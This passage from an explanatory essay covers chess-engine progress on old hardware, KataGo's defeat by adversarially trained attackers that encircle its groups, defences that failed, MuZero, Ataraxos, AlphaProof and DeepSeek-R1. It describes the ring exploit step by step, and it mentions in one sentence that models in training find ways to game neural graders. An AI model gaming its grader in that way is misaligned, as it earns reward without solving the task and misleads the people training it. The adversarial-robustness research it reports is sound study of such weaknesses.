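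The 70 points match the gain from 10 to 30 seconds. Going from 1 to 10 seconds gained more, about 125 points per tripling, so returns were already shrinking and 3300 may be slightly too high. If engine and human ratings were on the same scale, even the measured 3180 would give an expected score of about 90% against Kasparov, who was rated around 2800.

Notarianni (2026), in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi*, emphasises that Kasparov has not played the machine. Posch (2026), in *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC*, concludes only that the machine would probably have won at least a few games against him. That seems too cautious, because its estimated rating would have to be hundreds of points too high for Kasparov to be the favourite.

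### 720 points out of 1,335

Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 points gained, or 54%, to better programming. The figures match two differences in the one-second column, both measured from the 1996 Crafty on the Pentium Pro:

- Modern methods on the old computer: 2718 − 1999 = 719
- The old program on a modern computer: 2614 − 1999 = 615

These add up to 1,334, which matches 1,335 apart from rounding. So 1,335 appears to be the sum of two separate gains rather than a measured difference between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one. Adding the gains assumes that modern methods are worth as many points on a fast computer as on a slow one.

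Carlini's other measurements give some reason to doubt this. Modern methods gained Crafty 719 points at one second per move, but 591 at ten seconds. Ten times as much thinking time added 384 points to the old Crafty and 256 to the modernised one. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with diminishing returns.

If the two gains overlap, there is no single correct split between software and hardware, because each one's share depends on which you upgrade first. Suppose the modernised Crafty on the Ryzen were 1,200 points stronger than the old program on the old computer. If you upgrade the software first, it accounts for 719 of those points, or 60%. If you upgrade the hardware first, it accounts for 615 points, which leaves 585, or 49%, for the software.

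The claim that software contributed the larger part is also statistically weak. Both gains start from the same rating, so they differ by 2718 − 2614 = 104 points, and the combined margin of error is about 103. It would be safer to say that software contributed roughly half.

The choice of program also matters. The basic port of Stockfish was 497 points better than the 1996 Crafty on the Pentium Pro at one second per move, and the tuned version was 847 points better. Tuning the engine for the computer therefore added 350 points.

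### Earlier estimates

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which proposes two matches between an old engine and a new one. In one, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the new engine gets less and less computing power until the two play equally well. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more and more computing power until it catches up.

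Suppose the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power to match the old engine running on that computer, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new engine running on the new computer. Software progress is then worth a factor of 100 on the old hardware and 10,000 on the new. The second factor is larger because it also includes the work of adapting engines to bigger computers, which would not have helped a programmer in the 1990s.

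*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment close to the first match. Its author took Stockfish 8, from 2016, and repeatedly played it against a copy with half the thinking time, to estimate how strong it would be on slower and slower computers. Each halving cost more than the early ones had:

| Positions searched per move | Elo points lost by halving |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 8.7 million | 14 |
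| 2.2 million to 1.1 million | 35 |
| 137,000 to 68,000 | 175 |
| 8,500 to 4,300 | 335 |

The losses did not rise perfectly smoothly, but the trend is clear. Doubling the speed of a very slow computer can add over 300 points, while doubling the speed of a fast one adds hardly any. In a comparison that starts from slow hardware, hardware will therefore account for more of the progress.

The experiment suggested that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. PC programs of the time reached that level in about 2006. But speeds on computers that old are uncertain by a factor of a few, and an earlier version of the estimate put the gap at 15 years rather than about nine.

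The second match is harder to carry out. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports an attempt with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern PC. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much. Carlini avoided this problem by giving the weaker program the faster computer, which made the two sides even enough to measure the difference between them.

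After the failure with Rebel, the same experimenter compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years. The 2013 version gained 189 points with eight times as much computing power, but it needed 32 times as much to match the 2021 version.

The share of the gap that hardware would explain depends on the rating list. The two versions were 379 points apart on CCRL's list, which includes many different engines, so hardware would explain half the gap. In the Stockfish developers' tests, which match each version against earlier ones and so exaggerate progress, the gap was 631 points, and hardware would explain only 30% of it.

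Counting doublings of computing power avoids the choice between lists. The eightfold gain from hardware is three doublings and the 32-fold gain from software is five, so software contributed five of the eight doublings, or 63%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the ratio could differ in slow games.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) had found a smaller role for software. Across six areas of computing, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. This lower figure doesn't contradict the later chess experiments, because Grace studied different problems over different periods and, as AI Impacts notes in its summary of the work, machine learning has progressed faster since then.

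Budgets are another source of disagreement. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which covers chess and Go among other fields, finds that designers of leading systems spent more so that their computing power grew faster than hardware improved. Carlini's comparison of two desktops leaves out this spending. If he had started from Deep Blue, with its 480 chips, modern hardware would have had a much smaller advantage, and software would have received more of the credit.

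### Better search or better evaluation?

The 719 points that Crafty gained from modern methods came from both search improvements and a neural network. The two gains need to be separated because most of the search improvements belong to Deep Blue's tradition, while the network is part of the newer one.

Regan, writing before Stockfish adopted NNUE, credits two search methods with much of the progress in software. With late move reductions, the engine searches the first few moves on its list to full depth and the rest less deeply, since a move that looked poor in earlier rounds of the search is unlikely to be best. With the null move, the engine skips its own turn in the search, so the opponent moves twice in a row. If the engine's position is still excellent, it can usually abandon the line without looking for its own best move.

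Unlike alpha-beta cutoffs, both methods can miss something. Late move reductions can delay the discovery of a subtle checkmate, and passing gives a misleading result in endgames where any move makes a player's position worse. But both methods save an enormous amount of work. Regan estimates that late move reductions can cut the effective number of moves per position from alpha-beta's six to below two. Searching a million positions is enough to look about 8 plies ahead with six moves per position, and 20 plies with two.

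Regan also cites a 2014 test in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times faster. The result resembles Carlini's match, although Stockfish didn't have a neural network until six years later.

The figures for Stockfish 8 allow a rougher but more direct comparison, because that version used a handcrafted evaluation function rather than a neural network. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, it could search about 6,200 positions per second. At the experiment's assumed 22.5 seconds per move, that is about 140,000 positions per move, for an estimated rating of about 2980. This is well above Kasparov's rating, on a slower PC than Carlini's.

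Carlini's tuned Stockfish reached a rating of 3180 with 30 seconds per move. The difference is about 200 points, but this is only a rough guide because the ratings come from different sets of opponents. It reflects a faster processor, slightly more thinking time and a decade of improvements to search, as well as the network. Stockfish gained about 90 points on modern hardware when its developers added NNUE in 2020. The gain may have been smaller on the old PC, because the Pentium Pro lacks the instructions that let newer processors add many small numbers at once.

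Better search and better handcrafted evaluation therefore seem to have been enough to put the old PC ahead of Kasparov, and neural networks made it stronger still.

### Computing power for training and for play

Carlini's experiment limits the computing power an engine uses during a game, but not the computing power used to create it. This distinction hardly mattered for Deep Blue, because people had written most of its evaluation function. Training a neural network takes a large amount of computation, but anyone can then copy the finished weights to a much weaker computer.

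According to Notarianni, Carlini ported Stockfish 17, whose networks learned largely from Leela, which had learned by playing against itself on thousands of modern computers.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games. With about 80 moves per game, counting both sides, and 800 rounds of search per move, it had to evaluate about 2.8 trillion positions, each requiring about 1.5 billion multiplications. In 1995, a 200 MHz processor that managed one multiplication per cycle would have needed 7.5 seconds for each position and nearly 700,000 years for the whole run. A thousand such processors would have needed almost 700 years. Leela has played many times more games than AlphaZero did in training.

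A Pentium Pro could run Stockfish 17's networks, but nobody in 1995 could have produced them. A cruder network, trained like Stockfish's first one on scores from an engine's own search, might have been possible. At one second per position, a hundred Pentium Pros could have scored 100 million positions in about 12 days. But those scores would have come from a program like the 1996 Crafty and been much less accurate than those from the Stockfish of 2020, so it's unclear how much such a network would have improved an engine's play.

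Search improvements also depend on modern hardware, though less completely. Most are small, so it takes many games to distinguish them from luck. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251201-1635* (2025) lists a typical change to Stockfish's search. In a test of 52,640 fast games, the changed version won 13,701 and lost 13,361, a gain of about 2 Elo points. At one second per move, a Pentium Pro would have needed seven weeks for this test, and Stockfish's developers run thousands of tests a year.

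However, a search rule is a few lines of code, and a programmer can think of one without a training run. Testers also need far fewer games to detect the large improvements, such as late move reductions, than to detect a 2-point change. Deep Blue's designers already knew of similar methods.

Carlini writes that "we could easily have beaten Kasparov without building Deep Blue". That is probably true of the hardware, since an ordinary PC of the time was fast enough to run the necessary program. But programmers in 1996 would have had to find the right search rules and evaluation weights with computers that could test only a tiny fraction of what Stockfish's developers have tested. Part of the apparent software improvement in the experiment therefore comes from faster computers, used in development and training instead of during the game.

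## KataGo and the ways strong Go programs still lose

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and in ordinary play it is far better than any human. But researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo in nearly every game, even though amateurs can beat that opponent. KataGo also lost a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, who had a two-stone head start in every game.

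### What KataGo added to AlphaZero's method

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learns through the same self-play loop as AlphaZero, and Wu's additions mostly made this learning cheaper. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe several of them:

- The network also predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. KataGo ignores these predictions when it chooses a move, but they speed up training. A finished game has only one winner to learn from, but 361 points with an owner.
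- The amount of search varies during self-play. Short searches produce more finished games, and occasional long ones produce better moves to imitate.
- Some layers summarise the whole board at once, so information doesn't have to spread across it through small filters.
- The input includes handcrafted features, such as which stones a player could capture in a ladder. AlphaGo had similar features, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped.

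KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after 513 GPU-days of training (the work of 513 graphics processors for one day). ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. By the time of Wang and colleagues' study, KataGo's training had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days. Volunteers still donate computing power to continue the training, according to KataGo's release notes from May 2026.

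### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program as strong on average as KataGo is also strong in its worst games. They trained attackers with a loop much like KataGo's own, except that every game was against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. Each attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

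The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against an early version. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, a player's territory doesn't count if stray enemy stones remain in it, even if the player could easily capture them. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too. KataGo's losses hardly count as a failure of skill, since human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones. The attacker needed only 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of what KataGo had used.

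The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a second attacker. This one learned to exploit a real weakness involving encircled groups of stones.

| Attacker's method | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | None | 99.9% |
| Encircling | None | 100% |
| Encircling | 4,096 rounds | 95.7% |
| Encircling | 10 million rounds | 72% |

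Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of the top 100 players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 rounds of search, it is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker used only 600 rounds.

Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That could still be around 2,000 GPU-days, about four times what the first KataGo needed to overtake ELF OpenGo, so the second weakness was not easy to find.

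Elo ratings can't describe these results. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Any ratings for the four will predict that at least one of them loses to an opponent it regularly beats.

### The ring on the board

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
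3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures all of it.

Losing such a large group usually loses the game. An amateur who saw the ring in danger could count its remaining empty points and rescue it several moves earlier. Since the attacker's other moves are poor, the amateur would then win easily.

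People can also carry out the attack, though a computer discovered it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study and a strong amateur player, learned it from the attacking program's games and used it to beat top programs, choosing every move without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can do this consistently.

The trick also works against other strong Go programs that the attacker never played in training. In a separate study cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 rounds of search per move.

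### Why self-play missed it

In self-play, a program always faces an opponent that is playing to win, so you might expect it to find its own weaknesses. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that loops like the one above, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as the players improve.

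But actual self-play covers only positions the program reaches, and both sides have the same blind spots. If the network wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side has a reason to aim for one, so few training games correct the mistake.

The mistake also barely affects the program's results in training. Suppose rings decide one self-play game in 100,000 and KataGo misjudges them every time. Fixing this would raise its score against an equal opponent by 0.001 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of an Elo point. But an opponent who makes a ring in every game can use the same mistake to win every game.

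More search helps KataGo against the attacker. Increasing it about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million rounds, raised KataGo's win rate from about 4% to 28%, so it still lost most of the games. The extra rounds mostly use the same network, which wrongly evaluates many of the positions along the way.

Older programs had blind spots too, which is why Deep Thought did worse in matches than in tournaments. So a program can be strong on average and weak in particular positions without using a neural network. The bigger difference is in how developers can fix these weaknesses. When Deep Blue misjudged rooks on files, its team could redesign that feature. KataGo has no rule for rings that its developers could rewrite, so they have to change its training without knowing whether that will fix the problem.

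### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether such changes work. Its authors set two goals: the program should not make mistakes that people could easily correct, and an attacker trained with little computation should not be able to beat it reliably. They considered Go a favourable case, because the programs are already far better than people and every game has an opponent trying to win. They tried three defences:

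- **Training on prepared positions.** The program learns from positions that people have set up to contain rings, as well as from its usual games.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Researchers train an attacker, train the program against it, then train a new attacker against the improved program, and so on.
- **A different network.** A vision transformer replaces the convolutional network.

Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the ring. In one case, the researchers took an attacker that the defended program could beat and trained it further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken. The attacker then won again with only a slight change to its method.

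The convolutional design can't be the whole explanation of the weakness, because a transformer proved vulnerable too. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so in a ring of stones the same information might travel all the way around and be counted twice. A transformer doesn't depend on neighbours in this way, so the experiment tested whether the convolutional design was to blame.

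In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes their analysis as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The 2024 experiment suggests that such networks will still need testing against rings, even if they play much better on average.

The repeated defences show that the network can learn to handle particular rings without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring needs rescuing. People usually learn that rule from a few examples. KataGo's skill is real, since it beats professionals in positions it has never seen, but it plays some kinds of position much better than others, and its average results don't show which kinds it plays poorly.

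### Shin Jin-seo's match in Seoul

Shin's match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Lee and Ke Jie had played AlphaGo without a handicap, but Shin thought nobody could beat a current program on those terms. Before the match, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* that Shin expected to be the favourite with three handicap stones and chose two as a fair challenge.

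With a two-stone handicap, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. In an even game, Black would have only one, and White would receive extra points for moving second. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, values Shin's two stones at about 17 points at the start of the game.

Shin played Black with two stones in all three games. 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) confirms this for the first game, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, for the second, and 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, for the third. (이데일리 also calls the match one in which the handicap changes with the results, but it stayed at two stones.)

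| Game | Date | Handicap | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | Two stones | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | July 19 | Two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | July 21 | Two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo made 145 moves in the second game, so it had at most 48 minutes of thinking time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* says the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides roughly equal chances. If they succeeded, a 2–1 score is about what you'd expect.

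Some English coverage made it sound like an even match. In a September headline, PC Gamer reported that a grandmaster had become the first human to win a series against an advanced AI engine, without mentioning the handicap. Its article also called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. 천 claimed only that Shin was the first player to beat it in an official game, and Shin did so with a two-stone handicap. Pelrine had already beaten top programs without a handicap by using the ring.

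Shin won differently. According to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, he lost the first game badly after KataGo made an unexpected early move. In the second, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. After that he mostly avoided fights and protected his lead. He said he felt pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing.

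羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) suggests that avoiding fights is nearly the only way for a person to keep such a lead. Human opponents become more cautious when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, because they assume it has already calculated the consequences.

If the two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up 12.5 of them in the second game and 5.5 in the third. These figures are rough, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, and one who is behind may take risks that increase the loss. But they help explain how a person could win with such a small handicap. Elo ratings depend on who wins, not on the margin. A program that reliably outplays a person by ten points will win nearly every even game but lose if it starts 17 points behind.

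So Shin's wins roughly show how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play, under time limits that weakened it. They are not evidence of a weakness like the one the attackers found. Some of the human skill in the match may also have come from KataGo, which 이 reports is the program Korean professionals use most widely for training.

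## Where self-play learning went after board games

AlphaZero and KataGo need exact rules and a board that both players can see. Many problems outside board games have neither. From 2019, researchers developed versions of self-play learning that worked without one or the other, and they also turned mathematical proof into a game that a program could practise. Meanwhile, developers of language models began training them with rewards that a computer can check, just as it can check who won a game of Go.

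### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise the end of the game. For MuZero, DeepMind replaced all of this with a neural network. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three functions:

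- The representation function, h, turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

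To examine move A followed by reply B, AlphaZero makes move A on an internal board and gives the new position to its network, then does the same with B. MuZero uses the real board only to compute the first hidden state, s₀. It then calculates s₁ = g(s₀, A) and s₂ = g(s₁, B), and uses f to get a policy and value for each state. It can therefore run much the same Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaZero, but through hidden states instead of positions.

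To train the three functions together, the program takes a position from a finished game and runs the model forward through the next five moves that were actually played. At each step it compares the model's predictions with what happened:

l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the five that follow. The value and policy errors are the same as in AlphaGo Zero's loss, so the policy again learns to match the search. The last term penalises large weights, as before.

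This formula doesn't require MuZero's hidden states to look like a board, so they can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and good moves. Earlier programs that learned a model of a video game often tried to predict every pixel of the next screen, including scenery that didn't affect the score.

MuZero still uses some knowledge of the rules. It gets a list of legal moves for the real position, but not for the positions it predicts during its search. The search can therefore include illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there. Researchers also still chose the input for each game. In chess, they gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of AlphaZero's eight so that it could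 predict draws correctly.

### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with both programs using 800 rounds of search per move. Its Go network was smaller, with 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each hidden state carries forward some of the computation from earlier in the line of play, so the network doesn't have to start over at every position.

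In Go, MuZero's search with a learned model matched one that used the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. Such long searches could have failed because small errors in one predicted position might grow in the next.

The other test was 57 Atari video games, which have no opponent and award points throughout. They can also last half an hour, so waiting for the final score would make learning slow. MuZero's value target adds up the rewards over the next few steps and then uses the search's estimate for everything after that. This is a form of the temporal-difference learning used in TD-Gammon. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a point scored 100 steps later counts as 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 0.74.

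In this table, 100% is the score of a human tester. R2D2 and LASER were leading programs that learned without a model of the game.

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 Atari games. Its lead in median score was small, and a few games with very high scores can dominate the mean. Its advantage is clearer with less data. The Reanalyze version searches positions from old games again with the latest network, which gives it better training examples without more play. Even so, it used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The standard version used 20 billion, or more than ten years of play.

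Search during play mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari games well when it followed its policy without searching, and more search stopped helping at about 100 rounds per move, perhaps because its model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Search still helped during training. When DeepMind replaced MuZero's training method with one that used no search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

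MuZero widened the range of games that one algorithm could learn, although each game still had its own network. It did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Why hidden information is harder

Stratego is a war game on a 10 × 10 board. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces and the lower rank usually loses. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

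The obvious difficulty with Stratego is that its pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands, few enough for a program to consider them all.

A subtler difficulty is that a move no longer has a value of its own. In chess, a good move stays good even if the opponent knows you will play it. In Stratego, you can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one. Your opponent will probably retreat if you rarely do this, but will attack if you do it often. So the value of a bluff depends on how you play in other situations, including ones that never arose in this game. Good players have to vary their moves at random, in the right proportions.

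Self-play can lead a program to cycle through strategies without improving, even though each version beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often will learn to beat itself with paper, then to beat paper with scissors, and then to beat scissors with rock.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and chose its moves without search. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on the largest online Stratego platform. But the best human players remained stronger, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a program called Ataraxos to overtake them, and *Nature* published their work on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

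### How Ataraxos differs from AlphaZero

Ataraxos uses one network to place the pieces and another to move them. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random weights and learns from games against itself, but in those games it chooses moves directly from its policy, without search. Training raises the probability of moves that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of others. This method is closer to how the original AlphaGo trained its policy through self-play than to AlphaZero, which learns to imitate its own search.

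To keep the learning from cycling through the same policies, the researchers limit how far each update can change the policy and also pull the policy towards random play. Both the updates and the pull start strong and weaken during training. If the pull weakens too fast, the program improves quickly at first but becomes predictable, which stops it from learning and often makes it easy to exploit.

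Ataraxos does look ahead when it plays a match, but it first has to guess what it is looking at. A third network, the belief network, learns from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see, including how the pieces have moved. Before each move, Ataraxos then takes these steps:

1. It draws a sample of likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network.
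2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and lets its move network play on for both sides, up to 40 plies.
3. It averages the predicted values of the positions it reaches.
4. It uses these averages to adjust its policy for the current decision, then draws its move at random from the adjusted policy.

The adjustment in step 4 works like one more training update for a single position. In a simplified form, which leaves out the pull towards random play, the program could multiply each probability by e^(3 × value) and then rescale the results to add up to 1:

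| Move | Policy before search | Average value | After multiplying | Policy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.738 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.12 |

B has the best value and becomes the most likely move, but Ataraxos would still play A or C more than half the time. A program that always played B here would reveal information about its pieces to anyone who had studied its games.

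Ataraxos samples whole continuations instead of growing a search tree. Go programs before 2006 did something somewhat similar with random games, but Ataraxos uses a strong policy to choose the moves and a value network to evaluate the position where each continuation ends.

### Fifteen wins, one loss and four draws

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four, a score of 85%. This margin was exceptional because Stratego involves so much risk and guesswork that even the best players regularly lose to weaker ones. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

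Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 per win and $50 per draw, for a total of $1,300. The long series makes the result more convincing than a short match would, but one person playing 20 games tests for weaknesses much less thoroughly than the programs that researchers trained to beat KataGo.

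Training Ataraxos took 163 million self-play games. It ran for a week on 16 graphics processors, then for four days on four of them for the belief network, and cost a few thousand dollars. According to the Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), DeepNash played about 34 times as many games and trained for two to three months on 1,024 of Google's chips. The Ataraxos team estimates that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

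Part of the saving came from a simulator that the researchers wrote to run on graphics processors, with a target of about ten million board updates per second. Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, which suggests a better learning method, since a faster simulator doesn't reduce the number of games needed.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, their program won all four of its 50-game series against top players. It also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the leading programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. All of these games have exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly. Ataraxos still needs such rules, unlike MuZero, though it does not need the visible board that AlphaZero did.

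### AlphaProof and proof as a game

Mathematics has exact rules and no hidden information, and a computer can check the result, but it is difficult because there are few limits on what you can try next. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

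Each statement to prove is a separate game. The position is the list of what the program may assume and what it still has to show. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. One tactic in the paper defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, as in the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't work, and the program wins when nothing remains to be shown. It can't win with a plausible but faulty argument, because Lean's checker would not accept it.

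AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic, which encourages short proofs. Some tactics split the task into several parts, all of which need proof, and the score then counts only the part with the longest proof. If a tactic creates one part that takes three more tactics and another that takes five, the score is −1 − 5 = −6, while adding both parts would give −9. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

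AlphaProof's search resembles AlphaZero's, with a network that suggests proof steps, called tactics, and predicts how many steps remain. It needs only one tactic that works but must prove every part that tactic creates, much as a chess player needs only one good move but an answer to every reply. A chess player chooses from about 35 moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of text. AlphaProof therefore samples tactics from its network, taking more samples at important points in the search.

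AlphaProof's network was already trained when it started to learn from its own attempts. The network, a transformer with 3 billion weights, had first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It had then learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. Theorem proving has no opponent, so self-play could not supply new ones. The researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which produced about 80 million statements. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could learn from any precise statement by proving or disproving it. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days.

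For very hard problems, AlphaProof can also train on the spot. It generates many variations of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, practises on those and then returns to the original. The results on earlier competition problems separate this from the effect of longer search:

| Average computation per problem | Method | International Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
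|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for university students, and the olympiad set has no geometry problems. Searching 360 times as long solved about another 11% of the problems in each set. Training on variations of the problems solved still more, but took at least a hundred times as much computation.

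### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of the human contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. No AI system had reached medal level before.

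Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. Each solution took two to three days, much longer than the contestants had. The two problems it failed to solve were both in combinatorics. In earlier tests, it had solved 20% of combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

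DeepMind had already applied the approach to computer science. AlphaTensor found more efficient ways to multiply matrices by treating the search as a game. AlphaDev did the same for sorting, one of the most common operations in computing.

### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1, a language model that had learned to reason through problems before answering. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes R1-Zero, an experimental version whose training is easier to compare with AlphaZero's.

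R1-Zero started from a model already trained to predict text. For each training question, it wrote 16 answers. A program checked each answer by comparing the final result with the known one in mathematics or by running tests in programming. A small set of rules also covered format. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

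The training compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, ignoring format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

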